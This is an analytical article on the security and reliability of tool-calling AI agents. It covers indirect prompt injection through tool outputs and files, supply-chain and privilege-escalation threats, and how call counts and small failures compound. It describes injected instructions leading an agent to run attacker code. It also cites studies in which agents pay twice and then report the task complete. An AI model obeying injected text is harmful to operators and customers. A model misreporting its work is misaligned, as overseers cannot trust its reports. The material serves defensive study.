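# The attack surface of AI agents that make hundreds of API calls per task

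## How a tool-calling agent works and where it can be reached

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools, which are functions or outside services such as a web search, a company database or an email account. The model picks a tool, reads the result, and repeats this until the task ends. Each request to a tool is a tool call, and it usually travels through an application programming interface (API), the agreed format for requests between programs. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and work through documents. One task can take many calls. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of how the company's coding agent works, mentions "hundreds of tool calls in a single turn".

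Each API call an agent makes is a point where the task can go wrong or an outsider can interfere. In a conventional web service, a programmer decides in advance which programs to call, in what order, and what to do with the responses. An agent makes those decisions while it runs, based partly on text that strangers wrote.

The term "agent" has no settled definition, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. The brief's working definition is "a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks" for a user. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, adds that the outcome of one action informs the next decision. This property matters most for security because anyone who can influence an outcome can influence what the agent does next.

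### The loop

Each pass starts from the context, which is all the text the model receives when choosing the next step. The context contains the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the results of earlier calls, and a definition of every available tool. *ToFu* (2026), a study of the boundary between models and tools, describes a tool definition as containing a name, a plain-language description, and the arguments with their types. The model has no other information about what the tool does.

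The model produces more text from its context. If the text is a tool call, it names one tool *T* and supplies a value for each argument, which *ToFu* writes as *C* = ⟨*T*, {*a*₁ = *v*₁, …, *aₙ* = *vₙ*}⟩. Nothing has happened outside the model yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." A surrounding program, called the harness or orchestrator, parses the call, attaches any password or key the service requires, sends the request and waits for the response. The harness then adds the response to the context, and the model produces text again. According to *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a systematization of research on attacks against agents, the loop stops when the agent reaches the goal, uses up its budget or refuses to continue.

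So the context grows with every call. OpenAI treats this as an engineering problem, because hundreds of calls may exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. It is also a security problem, because a response from the tenth call is still in the context at the two-hundredth unless the harness has cut or summarized it.

Developers used to write a separate connector for each pairing of a model with a data source. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted, replaced much of that work. Under MCP, a program called a server offers tools. When the agent's side requests a list of them, the server returns their descriptions and argument formats, which the harness puts into the context. An operator can therefore add a tool without writing any code for it. The drawback, according to *Data Governance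 for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), is that the agent discovers its tools at run time and decides from the server's own description whether and how to call them.

In an online shop's checkout, by comparison, a programmer has written down each call and the conditions under which it happens. When a customer presses a button, the shop's program looks up the price, charges the card through a payment company, requests a shipping label from a courier and stores the order. The payment company's response has a field that reads "approved" or "declined", and the code compares that field with the values it expects. If the response also contained a paragraph of English, the code would ignore it.

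Attackers break into such services, for instance by SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a database command. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates the defences against SQL injection as mature but prompt injection as an open problem. A programmer can keep commands and data apart in a database query, whereas a model receives both together as text in its context.

### Attack surface, trust boundary, indirect prompt injection

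A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can influence it or take something from it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that an agent's attack surface grows with the product of its added parts (tools, memory, credentials, links to other agents), not their sum. Nobody has measured such a product, so the claim is best read as a point about combinations. A tool that reads files and a tool that sends email are each harmless alone, but an agent with both can send files out of the company. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five tools to 190 with 20.

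A trust boundary is a point where data from a party the operator does not control enters a part of the system that acts on it. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), an analysis of open agent systems, uses a wider definition that also covers interfaces inside the system. It lists seven boundaries, including those between planning and execution and between stored memory and future sessions. A single attack may cross several boundaries in sequence.

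How much trust the boundary between agent and tool deserves depends on which way the data flows. *ToolMinimize* (2026), which is about the private data that agents reveal in their calls, classes the boundary as semi-trusted because the operator chose the tool but someone else runs it under their own data policies. That is reasonable for the data an agent sends. Dehghantanha and Homayoun are stricter about the data it receives, and say operators must handle all tool outputs defensively, along with web pages and user input. The stricter view fits an agent better, since choosing a tool does not guarantee that everything it returns will be safe.

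This arrangement exposes the agent to indirect prompt injection. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines this as malicious instructions in external content, such as a web page, an email or a tool result, that the application later adds to the prompt. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model. Jailbreaking, a separate concept, means getting a model to break its safety rules, regardless of who does it or how.

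Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the indirect kind with a coding assistant that can browse the web and run commands. A user asks it to find a popular project and set up a copy. An attacker has planted an instruction in the project's introductory file, and when the agent reads the file, it downloads and runs the attacker's program. The attacker never had access to the agent. In a chatbot without tools, the same instruction could at worst have produced a bad answer, which is why Hashemi Natanzi and Tang ask what authority the model had when it read the text.

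### An invented example: sixty invoices

Suppose a company has an agent check 60 supplier invoices at the end of the month. The agent makes five calls for each invoice, or 300 in total. It reads the supplier's email, reads a web page about the supplier, fetches an exchange rate from an outside service, reads the matching order in the company's own database, and writes an entry to the accounts.

Of the 300 responses, 120 are free text written by outsiders, in 60 emails and 60 web pages. The 60 exchange rates also come from outside but should contain little more than a number. The 60 order records come from within the company. The last 60 calls are state-changing, meaning they alter something outside the agent, in this case the company's books.

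If the agent works through all 60 invoices in one run and the harness drops nothing from the context, the email and web page for the first invoice are still there when the agent writes each of the 60 entries. Those for the second invoice are there for 59 entries, and so on down to the last, which gives 2 × (60 + 59 + … + 1) = 3,660 combinations of an outsider's text with a later write to the accounts. If the harness cleared the context after every invoice, there would be 120. The figure of 3,660 is an upper bound, since long runs force some trimming, and it counts only opportunities for an outsider's text to influence a write. Because the invoices share a context, one supplier's email can affect another supplier's payment, which could not happen in a conventional program that handles each invoice separately.

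### One call from end to end

Take the exchange-rate call for a single invoice, from a Norwegian supplier who bills in kroner. It looks like the dullest of the five.

The model first receives the tool's definition. If the company connected the tool through MCP, whoever runs the rate service wrote the description in that definition and can change it between runs. If they forget to specify whether the rate is kroner per euro or euros per krone, every conversion in the batch could be wrong. A dishonest owner can also advertise a harmless tool and run something else.

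Next the model has to choose a tool. It might skip the call and use an exchange rate from its training data, which would be an error. If two tools offer exchange rates, the wording of their descriptions can determine which one the model picks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber security agencies of five countries, warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Even a supplier with no criminal purpose therefore has a motive to write descriptions that make the model more likely to choose its tools.

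The model then fills in the arguments, in this case a currency and a date. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of agents that disclose private information through their calls, describes how the harness may validate, modify, block or execute what the model proposes. Most such checks concern format, so a wrong date can pass if it is well formed. If the tool has an optional text field for the purpose of the request, the model may fill it with the supplier's name and the amount owed, and this is also valid under the format. *The Claws in Plain Sight* notes that a correctly formatted value is not necessarily one that anyone authorized. Careless handling of arguments is far more dangerous when the tool executes code. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite an analysis called LLMSmith that reported 19 flaws across 11 agent frameworks through which an attacker could run code on the machine.

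The harness attaches the company's key for the rate service, so the model never needs to see it. But *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tools, notes that agent systems often keep their credentials in an ordinary file on the device, next to the agent's memory, and that a tool running there inherits the agent's access to both. The exchange-rate tool could then read the key to the accounts, which it doesn't need. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar hypothetical case, in which an attacker compromises a low-risk tool in a procurement agent's workflow, gains the agent's broad privileges, and then changes contracts and approves payments, while the logs show only a trusted agent at work. The extent of the damage depends on the permissions the company gave the agent.

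An agent's requests are no more vulnerable in transit than a web service's, and both can time out or be refused. Encryption stops a third party from altering the response on its way, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the rate service itself. Anthropic distinguishes client tools, which run in the operator's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on the model provider's machines. Requests from server tools never pass through the operator's network. When a request fails, a web service runs error-handling code that a programmer wrote, while an agent's harness typically passes the error message to the model, which then decides whether to retry, use another source or carry on without the rate.

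The response should be a number. If the number is false, a web service would book the wrong amount just as an agent would, though the agent may do better if the model detects that the rate looks odd. If the response also contains a sentence, the web service extracts the number and discards the rest, but the agent's harness places the whole response in the context unless somebody wrote a filter. The sentence can then affect all the calls that follow. This makes a compromised tool "simultaneously a malicious code execution threat and a prompt injection vector", in the words of the Frontier Model Forum.

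Last, the agent may save a note for next month, perhaps about which source of rates to use for Norwegian suppliers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that an injection affects only one session in a system without memory. A saved false note can remain after its source is gone, and next month's run then starts with it in the context.

Researchers have studied some of these points more than others. *Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 papers and found that prompt injection and the hijacking of an agent's course of action through its tools dominate the field, while corrupted memory and attacks that spread between agents are emerging concerns. Because the review measured research effort, it doesn't show how often criminals use each route.

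### The surfaces and the attackers

Tracing a single call leaves out the parts of an agent that the call doesn't pass through. Dehghantanha and Homayoun mark ten attack surfaces on a diagram of a typical agent and sort the attacks into eight groups. Two of the groups concern retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches an indexed collection of documents and adds the best matches to the context.

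| Surface | What an attack typically requires | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and content | A way to supply input or content | 60 emails and 60 web pages |
| RAG, indexing | Ability to change the collection | None, unless the company adds a searchable archive |
| RAG, retrieval | Unvetted sources or weak access control | None, for the same reason |
| Tool | A tool with loose argument checks | All five tools |
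| API and cloud | Keys with too broad a scope | Keys for email, rates, orders and accounts |
| State and memory | Memory that the agent can write to | Notes the agent keeps for next month |
| Multi-agent | Open or weakly authenticated messages | None, as the agent works alone |
| Supply chain | Trust in outside components | The harness, the model and any MCP server |

The list draws on about two dozen sources from 2023 to 2025 and gives no frequencies, so it can be used as a checklist but not to rank the dangers. For the invoice agent, three rows can be ruled out at once. The list also includes the supply chain, which an operator who monitors only a run's traffic would miss.

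Dehghantanha and Homayoun also distinguish five classes of attacker. An external attacker has no special access and approaches the agent as an ordinary user or through public channels. A malicious content provider controls something the agent may read. A supply-chain attacker tampers with a component before the operator installs it. An insider can access the configuration, the secrets or the system prompt. The fifth attacker has taken over a service the agent relies on, such as the exchange-rate provider.

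For an agent that reads its own mail, the first two classes are nearly the same. Nobody outside the company can type to the invoice agent, but anyone who knows the address for invoices can send it text by email. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, who use seven attacker models, also expect a realistic adversary to move between them. In their account, the adversary begins as a user, plants text on a public page, waits for an agent to retrieve it, and uses the agent's behaviour to gain further access.

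By contrast, Dehghantanha and Homayoun define a trusted computing base, the set of components whose compromise undermines the security of the whole system. They include the model's weights, the system prompt, the machinery that executes and confines tools, the store of secrets, and the pipeline that indexes the company's own documents. They also tell operators to treat the model as an "untrusted code generator" and to validate its output before anything executes it. These positions are compatible because an operator has to rely on the weights being the ones it chose, but cannot rely on the output, which depends on a context that outsiders helped to write.

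They propose a measure of how near the danger lies, which they call privilege-escalation distance. Draw the stages of the system as points and add an arrow wherever one stage can influence another. The distance is the length of the shortest path from any untrusted input to any privileged action:

PED = min dist(*u*, *π*), over all untrusted inputs *u* and privileged actions *π*.

In the invoice example, one arrow runs from a supplier's email to the model and another from the model to the accounts, so the distance is two, as it is for all 120 outsider texts. Requiring human approval before each entry would make it three. The distance depends on how finely the stages are drawn and ignores how likely each step is, so it can be used to compare two designs on the same diagram but not two different companies.

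Set beside a conventional web service, the agent differs in three respects that bear on its exposure.

| | Conventional web service | Tool-calling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Call frequency | Code sets the calls for each request | The model decides as it goes, sometimes making hundreds of calls in a run |
| Trust in responses | Code extracts the expected fields and ignores the rest | Whole responses enter the context and can influence later calls |
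| Autonomy | A programmer chose every possible action beforehand | The model chooses actions during the run, within its permissions |

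## How many calls an agent makes, compared with a web service

The number of calls an agent makes depends on which kind is counted. A run includes tool calls, model calls, in which the harness sends input to the language model to get its next output, and network requests, which are messages that tools send to other machines. A tool call that reads a local file makes no network requests, while a single web-search call may contact dozens of sites.

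Counts of tool calls, model responses and network requests can differ a good deal within a single run. In *INTERLOCK* (2026), Hao, He and colleagues describe a system that generates practice tasks for agents. Its 32,370 recorded runs averaged 42.1 tool calls but only 27.6 model responses, because a model can request several tools in one response. Under their counting rules, each of those requests is a separate tool call, and a web request that the software resends adds no response. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), an analysis of one day's traffic from three deployed agents, reports auxiliary model calls that come from the harness and have little to do with the task's own steps. It also found the same tool requests recurring across users, so a harness that stored earlier answers could respond to some tool calls without a network request.

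Counting tool calls instead of requests can hide timeouts and retries. Suppose that 15 of the invoice agent's 60 exchange-rate requests time out once and are retried, so the rate service receives 75 requests in total. If the tool's own software retries without reporting the errors to the model, the log has only 60 tool calls. If the harness passes each error to the model and the model repeats the call, the log has 75 tool calls, and the retries also require extra model calls.

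The tool call is the most useful unit for judging exposure to hostile text, since its response normally enters the context. Network requests are better for studying outages, and model calls for estimating cost. The figures below are counts of tool calls unless stated otherwise.

### Calls a task needs and calls an agent makes

A raw count of calls includes detours, double checks and repeats after failure as well as the calls a task needs. Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *BizAgentBench*, come closest to separating the necessary calls from the rest. They built 50 tasks from the procedures of a large payments company, wrote a reference solution for each, and ran it to confirm that it meets every requirement. The reference solutions average 111.8 tool calls, ranging from 51 to 282. These solutions show that the tasks are feasible but may not be the shortest ones, so even these counts only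 approximate the number of calls a task needs.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the models tested, averaged 191.3 calls on the same tasks, about 80 more than the reference solutions. Almost all of the extra calls were reads. The model made 111.1 database queries per run, compared with 59.2 in the reference solutions, and 43.3 document searches and reads, compared with 11.5. It made 26.9 calls to the business tools, slightly fewer than the reference solutions' 28.7. Only 2.0 calls per run returned an error, so failures explain little of the excess. Another 16.4 exactly repeated an earlier database query and returned the same result.

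A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, made nearly the same number of calls, 187.2 per run, but more than half of them (101.6) returned errors, mostly because it kept querying records it couldn't access. It completed none of its 150 runs successfully. An operator who saw only the call totals would think the two agents behaved similarly.

Not all calls above the reference count were wasted. Zhao and colleagues calculated how DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would have scored if each run had stopped at twice the reference count, and its success rate fell from 43.3% to 26.7%. That probably overstates the effect of a limit, because they applied it to finished runs and the model had no chance to adapt by making fewer calls. Some of the repeated reads may also have been deliberate checks. Still, the extra calls added far more to what the agent read than to what it did. In this test, the agent read the company's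 own records and documents. An agent that browsed the web with the same habits would take in more text from strangers while making the same number of payments.

### Test tasks and real use

Other benchmarks give quite different totals. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) contains 114 tasks on a Linux desktop that require both mouse-and-keyboard work and typed commands. *ToolSpace* (Dong, Sun et al., 2026) generates tasks by chaining together tool calls from recorded agent runs.

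| Source | Runs counted | Average tool calls per run | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Reference solutions to 50 payment-company tasks | Mean 111.8, median 100.5 | 51 to 282 |
| Li and colleagues | Best-scoring run for each of 114 desktop tasks | Mean 88, median 76 | 14 to 471 |
| Hao and colleagues | 32,370 runs on generated professional tasks | Mean 42.1, median 40 | 95% of runs at or below 70 |
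| Dong and colleagues | 21,385 generated runs with at least five calls | Mean 18.9 | Maximum 209 |

Researchers choose or build such tasks to be long, so the averages are a poor forecast of ordinary work. Li and colleagues included a task only if an expert's solution had several alternating phases of desktop and command-line work. Dong and colleagues excluded 12,991 shorter runs from their average, which would otherwise be about 12 or 13. A task designer can also change the average easily. Leading models averaged 26.8 to 43.6 calls on AutomationBench, an existing set of workflow tasks, and 56.3 to 60.6 on the harder version that Dong and colleagues built from it.

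Not all of these calls are API calls to a remote service. The desktop tasks in *WeaveBench* run on a sealed machine that can reach only services set up for the task, and the tool calls include screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. One agent made 471 tool calls, none of which reached the open internet.

Records from real use suggest lower typical numbers and a long tail. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents at work, found that an agent takes about eight steps and 11 tool calls to handle one user request. The average session had more than nine requests, or roughly 100 tool calls, and the busiest 1% of sessions had 137 requests or more. A task therefore involves about ten calls if it means a single request, and about a hundred if it means a whole session.

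*AgentLogs* (2026) covers 28.5 million tool calls by agents on GitHub and reports an average of 45.6 per session, excluding sessions with empty logs. Almost all of the activity comes from GitHub's Copilot agent. *Agents for Everyone* (2026), an account of a workshop for people who maintain scientific databases, reports 5,816 calls in 153 sessions, or about 38 per session.

Office assistants may make fewer calls per session. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026), which studies agents in Microsoft 365, reports 121 million calls over 13.9 million sessions, or just under nine per session. These are mainly model calls, so the number of tool calls could be higher or lower. The same study lists another large trace with 761 million calls in 13.5 million sessions, or about 56 per session, more than six times as many.

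On this evidence, a deployed agent makes about ten tool calls for an ordinary request and tens to around a hundred in a working session. OpenAI reports that its coding agent sometimes makes several hundred calls in a run, but such runs are unusually long.

### A web service can make just as many

A conventional web service can make this many calls to answer a single tap on a phone. Large internet companies divide their applications into microservices, small programs that each do one job and call one another over the company's network. *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) analysed 6.5 million traces from one day in December 2022, covering three types of request. A trace is a record of how a request spreads through the system.

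| Type of request at Meta | Median service executions | 99th percentile | Median depth | Median width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the notifications tab | 498 | 8,911 | 4 | 472 |
| Ranking items, such as posts in a feed | 4 | 10,667 | 2 | 3 |
| Managing advertisements | 2 | 1,233 | 2 | 1 |

Depth and width describe the shape of a request. A request can be drawn as a tree, with the first service on the top line, the services it calls on the line below, and so on. Depth is the number of lines, including the first, and width is the number of calls on the fullest line. If one service calls three others and each of them calls three more, there are 13 executions, with a depth of 3 and a width of 9.

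The typical notification request is therefore extremely flat, with most of its several hundred executions on one line. It also involves a median of only 13 different programs. Huye and colleagues attribute this shape partly to sharding, which splits a large collection of data across many storage machines. To assemble a list of notifications, the service has to fetch parts of it from a great many of those machines.

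These counts are probably too low. Meta's tracing system stops recording some branches to save resources, and it disproportionately loses deeper ones. The traces of ranking requests always start partway through a larger request, so they leave out whatever came before.

Studies of Google and Alibaba support the same conclusion, although they count calls differently. In *A Cloud-Scale Characterization of Remote Procedure Calls*, Seemakhupt, Stephens and colleagues (2023) examined more than 10,000 kinds of remote procedure call, in which one program asks another machine to run a function. For each kind, they counted all the further calls that one call set off, directly or through others. Half of the kinds had a median of 13 or fewer, but for most kinds a rare call set off more than a thousand. Google's trees of calls were also wider than they were deep. In *Complexity at Scale*, Winchester,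 Xu and colleagues (2025) found that Alibaba's microservices made 97 billion calls to one another for 15 billion incoming requests over two weeks of 2022, an average of about 6.5 calls per request.

Agents don't generally make more calls than web services. The median notification request at Meta had more service executions than the longest desktop run in *WeaveBench* had tool calls. An agent does make far more calls than a small program such as the online shop's checkout, which has a handful of fixed steps.

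The two counts are also taken at different layers. When an agent calls an outside service, that service receives a request that may trigger a tree of program executions. Looking up one supplier's web page might involve dozens of programs at the company that hosts it, while the agent's log shows one tool call and one response. A full trace of an agent's run would include many web-service requests, each with its own depth and width of executions.

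### Where the difference lies

Depth and width do not distinguish agents from web services either. The harness normally makes all of an agent's tool calls itself, so a run with 300 of them has a depth of 2 and a width of 300, much like a notification request. The two differ greatly in whether one call has to wait for the answer to another, but depth only records which program called which. A service that asks hundreds of storage machines for their share of a list can write every request before it receives any response, while an agent often cannot write its second call until it has read the response to its first.

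Conventional services have chains of this kind too. Huye and colleagues give the example of a service that first fetches an authentication token, which proves who is asking, and then passes it along in its later calls. A programmer chose to pass on only the token from that response, whereas an agent carries the whole response forward.

Dong and colleagues searched recorded runs for links between consecutive calls, using fixed rules rather than a model's judgement. In 69% of the links they kept, the second call used a value from the first response, such as an identifier. In 25%, the second call read or changed something that the first had altered, and in 6% the first call failed and the agent succeeded with a different tool. These shares do not measure how often one call depends on the one before, because they cover only the links that were kept. The rules would also miss looser influence,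 such as when an email assures the agent that a supplier is already approved and the agent skips a check as a result, because no value passes from one call to another.

The model also picks the calls during the run. This differs from a web service, but the difference is easy to exaggerate because a web service's calls are also hard to predict. At Meta, knowing which service received a request, and through which of its functions, did not predict how many calls would follow. At Alibaba, Winchester and colleagues found one service with more than three million distinct sets of calls. But they describe the dependencies between microservices as "fixed in underlying code", so an engineer can in principle read the code and list everything a request could set off. No such list exists for an agent's run. In *BizAgentBench* an agent starts with nine tools, through which it can discover and use 601 more,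 and nothing written beforehand determines which ones it will call or in what order.

The Meta, Google and Alibaba figures describe traffic among a company's own programs, whereas agents can also call outside services. The runs in *ToolSpace* used tools from an average of 2.3 separate environments, such as Gmail, Slack or Salesforce, and one run reached 22. Those tasks were generated, however, and deployed coding agents appear to call outside services less. In *AgentLogs*, 77% of calls were file operations or shell commands (typed instructions that run programs), and fewer than 4% were operations on GitHub, such as reading reported problems.

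Shell commands make that figure hard to interpret, because a command can also fetch something from the internet. In the database workshop, 47% of calls were shell commands, including requests to PubMed, an index of medical research. Tool names don't show which calls leave the organization, so an operator who wants to know how many do should count destinations in the network traffic. An agent that does research or office work is likely to send a large share of its calls outside, while one that edits code may send few.

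### The invoice agent's 300 calls

The invoice agent makes 300 tool calls if nothing fails. Of these, 120 go to other organizations' servers, 60 for web pages and 60 for exchange rates. The 60 emails come from the company's own mailbox, but outsiders wrote them.

For each invoice, the agent has to read the email first, which gives the supplier's name, the currency and the order number. The web page, the exchange rate and the order record all depend on those details but not on one another, so the agent could request them together. The entry in the accounts depends on all four responses, so it comes last. Each invoice therefore takes three sequential steps, and no invoice depends on another. If the invoices were in a fixed format, a conventional program could process all 60 in three rounds: 60 emails, then 180 lookups, then 60 entries.

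An agent that requests the same 300 calls one at a time needs 301 model calls, including one for its closing message. At the *INTERLOCK* average of about 1.5 tool calls per response, an agent needs around 200. An agent that copies the conventional program and requests each round as a single batch needs four.

The four-call version is quick, and calls within a batch can't influence each other, because the model writes all of them before any response arrives. But it is the worst of these arrangements for the accounts. By the third round the context holds all 120 texts from outsiders, so each text can influence all 60 entries the model then writes. That gives 60 × 120 = 7,200 pairs of an outsider's text and a later entry, compared with 3,660 when the agent finishes one invoice before starting the next, and 120 when the harness clears the context after each invoice. The agent makes 300 tool calls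 in all three cases.

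## How small failures add up over hundreds of calls

An agent's calls can fail without an attacker. A service may be slow, a supplier's website may have moved, or the model may fill in a date that does not exist. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tested agents on solvable tasks with unreliable tools and traced their failures more to missed anomalies and poor recovery than to the amount of tool use. More calls create more chances for failure, but the result depends heavily on how the agent responds to each one.

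### Failures that need no attacker

*ParaRecover* (2026), a test of agents that run several calls at once, lists ordinary errors. The model may leave out a required argument or supply an impossible one, such as 32 February. It may name a tool that doesn't exist, pick the wrong one of two similar tools, or make calls the task doesn't need. It may also request two calls together when one needs the other's result. The tool may time out or return nothing.

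Deployed services add further problems, such as limits on how many requests a customer may send per minute. In the invoice example, the main types might look like this:

| Failure | In the invoice example | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent searches an archive of old orders | A normal response |
| Wrong argument | The agent swaps day and month | A valid rate for another date |
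| Timeout | The accounts system doesn't answer | An error, with the outcome unknown |
| Rate limit | The rate service refuses further requests for a minute | An error, often with a waiting time |
| Changed interface | The order database renames a field | Usually an error |
| Partial response | The database returns 20 of an order's 35 lines | A normal response |
| Stale response | The order record lacks this morning's correction | A normal response |
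| Repeated write | The agent books an invoice twice | Two confirmations |

Only three of the eight produce an error message, and the silent ones may be harder to handle. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 467 tasks in simulated web services. Excluding a group of tasks that no model solved, the models passed 92.0% of runs that centred on repairing a rejected request, where the error messages contained truthful hints. They passed 80.5% of runs that centred on choosing among look-alike sources, where a wrong choice can return plausible numbers.

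### How web services contain them

Conventional web services also depend on other services that can be slow or faulty, and programmers have standard defences. The code waits a fixed time for a response and then gives up, so that one slow service can't block everything waiting on it. If the call only read data, the code can send it again.

Writes are harder, because the agent can't tell from a timeout whether the write happened. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that creates an invoice through an outside service. If the call times out, the request may have failed, the service may have created the invoice but the reply was lost, or the service may still be processing the request. Sending the request again could bill the customer twice, and giving up could mean the customer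 is never billed.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to a write. The service stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result instead of repeating the write, so the caller can safely resend the request until it gets an answer. This works only if the service supports idempotency keys, and only for as long as it stores them.

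Programmers can also group several changes to one database in a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. A transaction can't cover an outside service that doesn't take part in it, so programmers write a compensating action for each step, such as a refund for a charge, and run it if a later step fails. Zhu and colleagues point out that the outcome of a compensating action can also be unknown, and that deleting a record doesn't take back a message someone has already received.

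### When the model improvises the recovery

Harnesses typically let the model decide how to respond to an error, which can be an advantage. If a service renames a field, a checkout program may fail until somebody fixes it, but a model can read the error message and correct its next request.

Repeated writes are more serious. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) recorded 25,930 runs of nine models using simulated services for billing, email, support tickets and similar work. Li made selected calls fail and compared the agents' actions with a ledger of what had taken effect. When a service had carried out a write and only the confirmation was lost, leading models repeated the write in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. Weaker models repeated it in 18%. When the original request was still on its way, the leading models checked, found no sign of the write, sent it again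 and caused a duplicate in 56% of runs. In 90% of runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

Li also proves that checking alone can't solve this. Suppose a payment request times out, and it is either lost for good or will take effect after a delay *δ*. Until its effect becomes visible, every check gives the same answer in both cases. An agent that always completes the task when the request is lost must send the payment again within some time *T*. If *δ* is longer than *T* plus the lag before new records show up in a search, the agent will also send it again when the request is only delayed, and the customer pays twice. Waiting longer helps if the service guarantees a maximum delay, but few services document one. In tests with delays of up to two hours, even an hour of waiting per run worked less well than idempotency keys. When Li let every write accept a key, the agents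 attached one in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes computing the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the approximate time. If a service doesn't accept keys, the method checks before each retry, which leaves a "small window" for duplicates. Li's results suggest that the window is large whenever requests are slow to take effect.

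A key computed from the content can also fail because an agent may word a retry differently. A conventional program resends the same request, but a model writes it again, as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. If the invoice agent first books "Invoice 4417, paper" and then retries with "Paper, inv. 4417", the two keys differ and the service books both.

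Small changes in wording can also affect whether a model uses a key correctly. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a timed-out call, its valid key, and a line mentioning another key that was not valid for that call. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the line called the other key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the line called it a "candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra retried correctly every time. The test covered only four tasks, and the models ran with reasoning switched off, so the exact numbers may not carry over. A programmed retry would not depend on such wording.

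Advice on recovery doesn't reliably help either. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) injected rate limits and server errors while agents filed an issue and a report in a real installation of GitLab, a platform for software projects. Agents that tried to finish too early received either a neutral reminder or a list of unfinished steps with advice. GPT-4o mini fully succeeded in 142 of 216 runs with the reminder, but in only 124 of 216 with the advice. In all 20 cases where the reminder worked and the advice failed, the agent had hit a rate limit of one or five seconds. It made no further calls and reported that it couldn't finish. The advice told agents to report incomplete work if a step remained blocked, but Gupta couldn't establish that this sentence was the cause. The much newer GPT-6.1 Sol also did worse with advice in one experiment, but in a later one it completed every recoverable case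 with or without a revised version of the advice.

An agent that gets past a changed interface once may still fail on it next time. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, gave 20 models series of tasks in 18 simulated applications and made unannounced changes to some rules, locations and tool paths. After the first task that a change affected, no model had recorded more than about 38% of the necessary updates in its notes. An invoice agent that missed such an update would start next month's run with outdated instructions for the database.

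### The chance of at least one uncorrected error

Suppose that every call has the same probability *p* of an error that the agent never corrects, and that errors are independent. One call goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* calls all go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one uncorrected error is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The columns below roughly match an ordinary request, a long working session and the invoice run.

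| Uncorrected errors per call | 10 calls | 100 calls | 300 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 26% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | 95% |

An operator who wants 99% of 300-call runs to finish without an uncorrected error needs (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.99, where *p* is the chance of such an error on each call. That gives *p* ≈ 0.0000335, or about one uncorrected error in 30,000 calls.

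*p* depends on how often the agent corrects its errors. If an agent makes errors in a share *e* of its calls and corrects a share *c* of those errors, then *p* = *e*(1 − *c*). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash received about two error messages in 191 calls on the payment company's tasks, or roughly 1%. At that rate, an agent that corrected nine errors in ten would have a 26% chance of an uncorrected error over 300 calls, and one that corrected 99 in 100 would have a 3% chance. Errors that produce no message would raise both figures.

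### Where the formula misleads

Errors in a run often share a cause, such as an exchange rate quoted the wrong way round. Suppose that nine runs in ten have no errors and the tenth has an error in 10% of its calls. The average error rate is 1% per call, and at that rate the formula predicts that 95% of 300-call runs will contain an error. In fact only 10% will, but those runs will have about 30 errors each and need much more repair than if the errors were spread evenly.

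Wan and colleagues tested the formula's logic by linking up to 20 subtasks into chains and also running each subtask alone. Multiplying the separate pass rates predicted that 41.4% of the 20-subtask chains would succeed, but 74.4% did. Part of the gap comes from grading, because a chain could pass without getting every earlier subtask right. They attribute the rest to correlation, since a model that handles the early part of a simulated service tends to handle the later part too, but they don't measure how much each explanation contributes. The successful 20-subtask runs needed a median of only 14 calls, so the result may not hold for runs of several hundred.

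Agents also recover from many of their errors, so a raw count of failed calls is a poor guide to success. In *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested models on 108 tasks across 32 applications, with around 20 rounds of tool calls per task. Models with more execution errors did not have significantly lower success rates, perhaps because error messages helped them understand the tools. But most models succeeded less often in their own runs with tool errors than in those without. The errors may not have caused the failures, since difficult tasks probably produce more of both.

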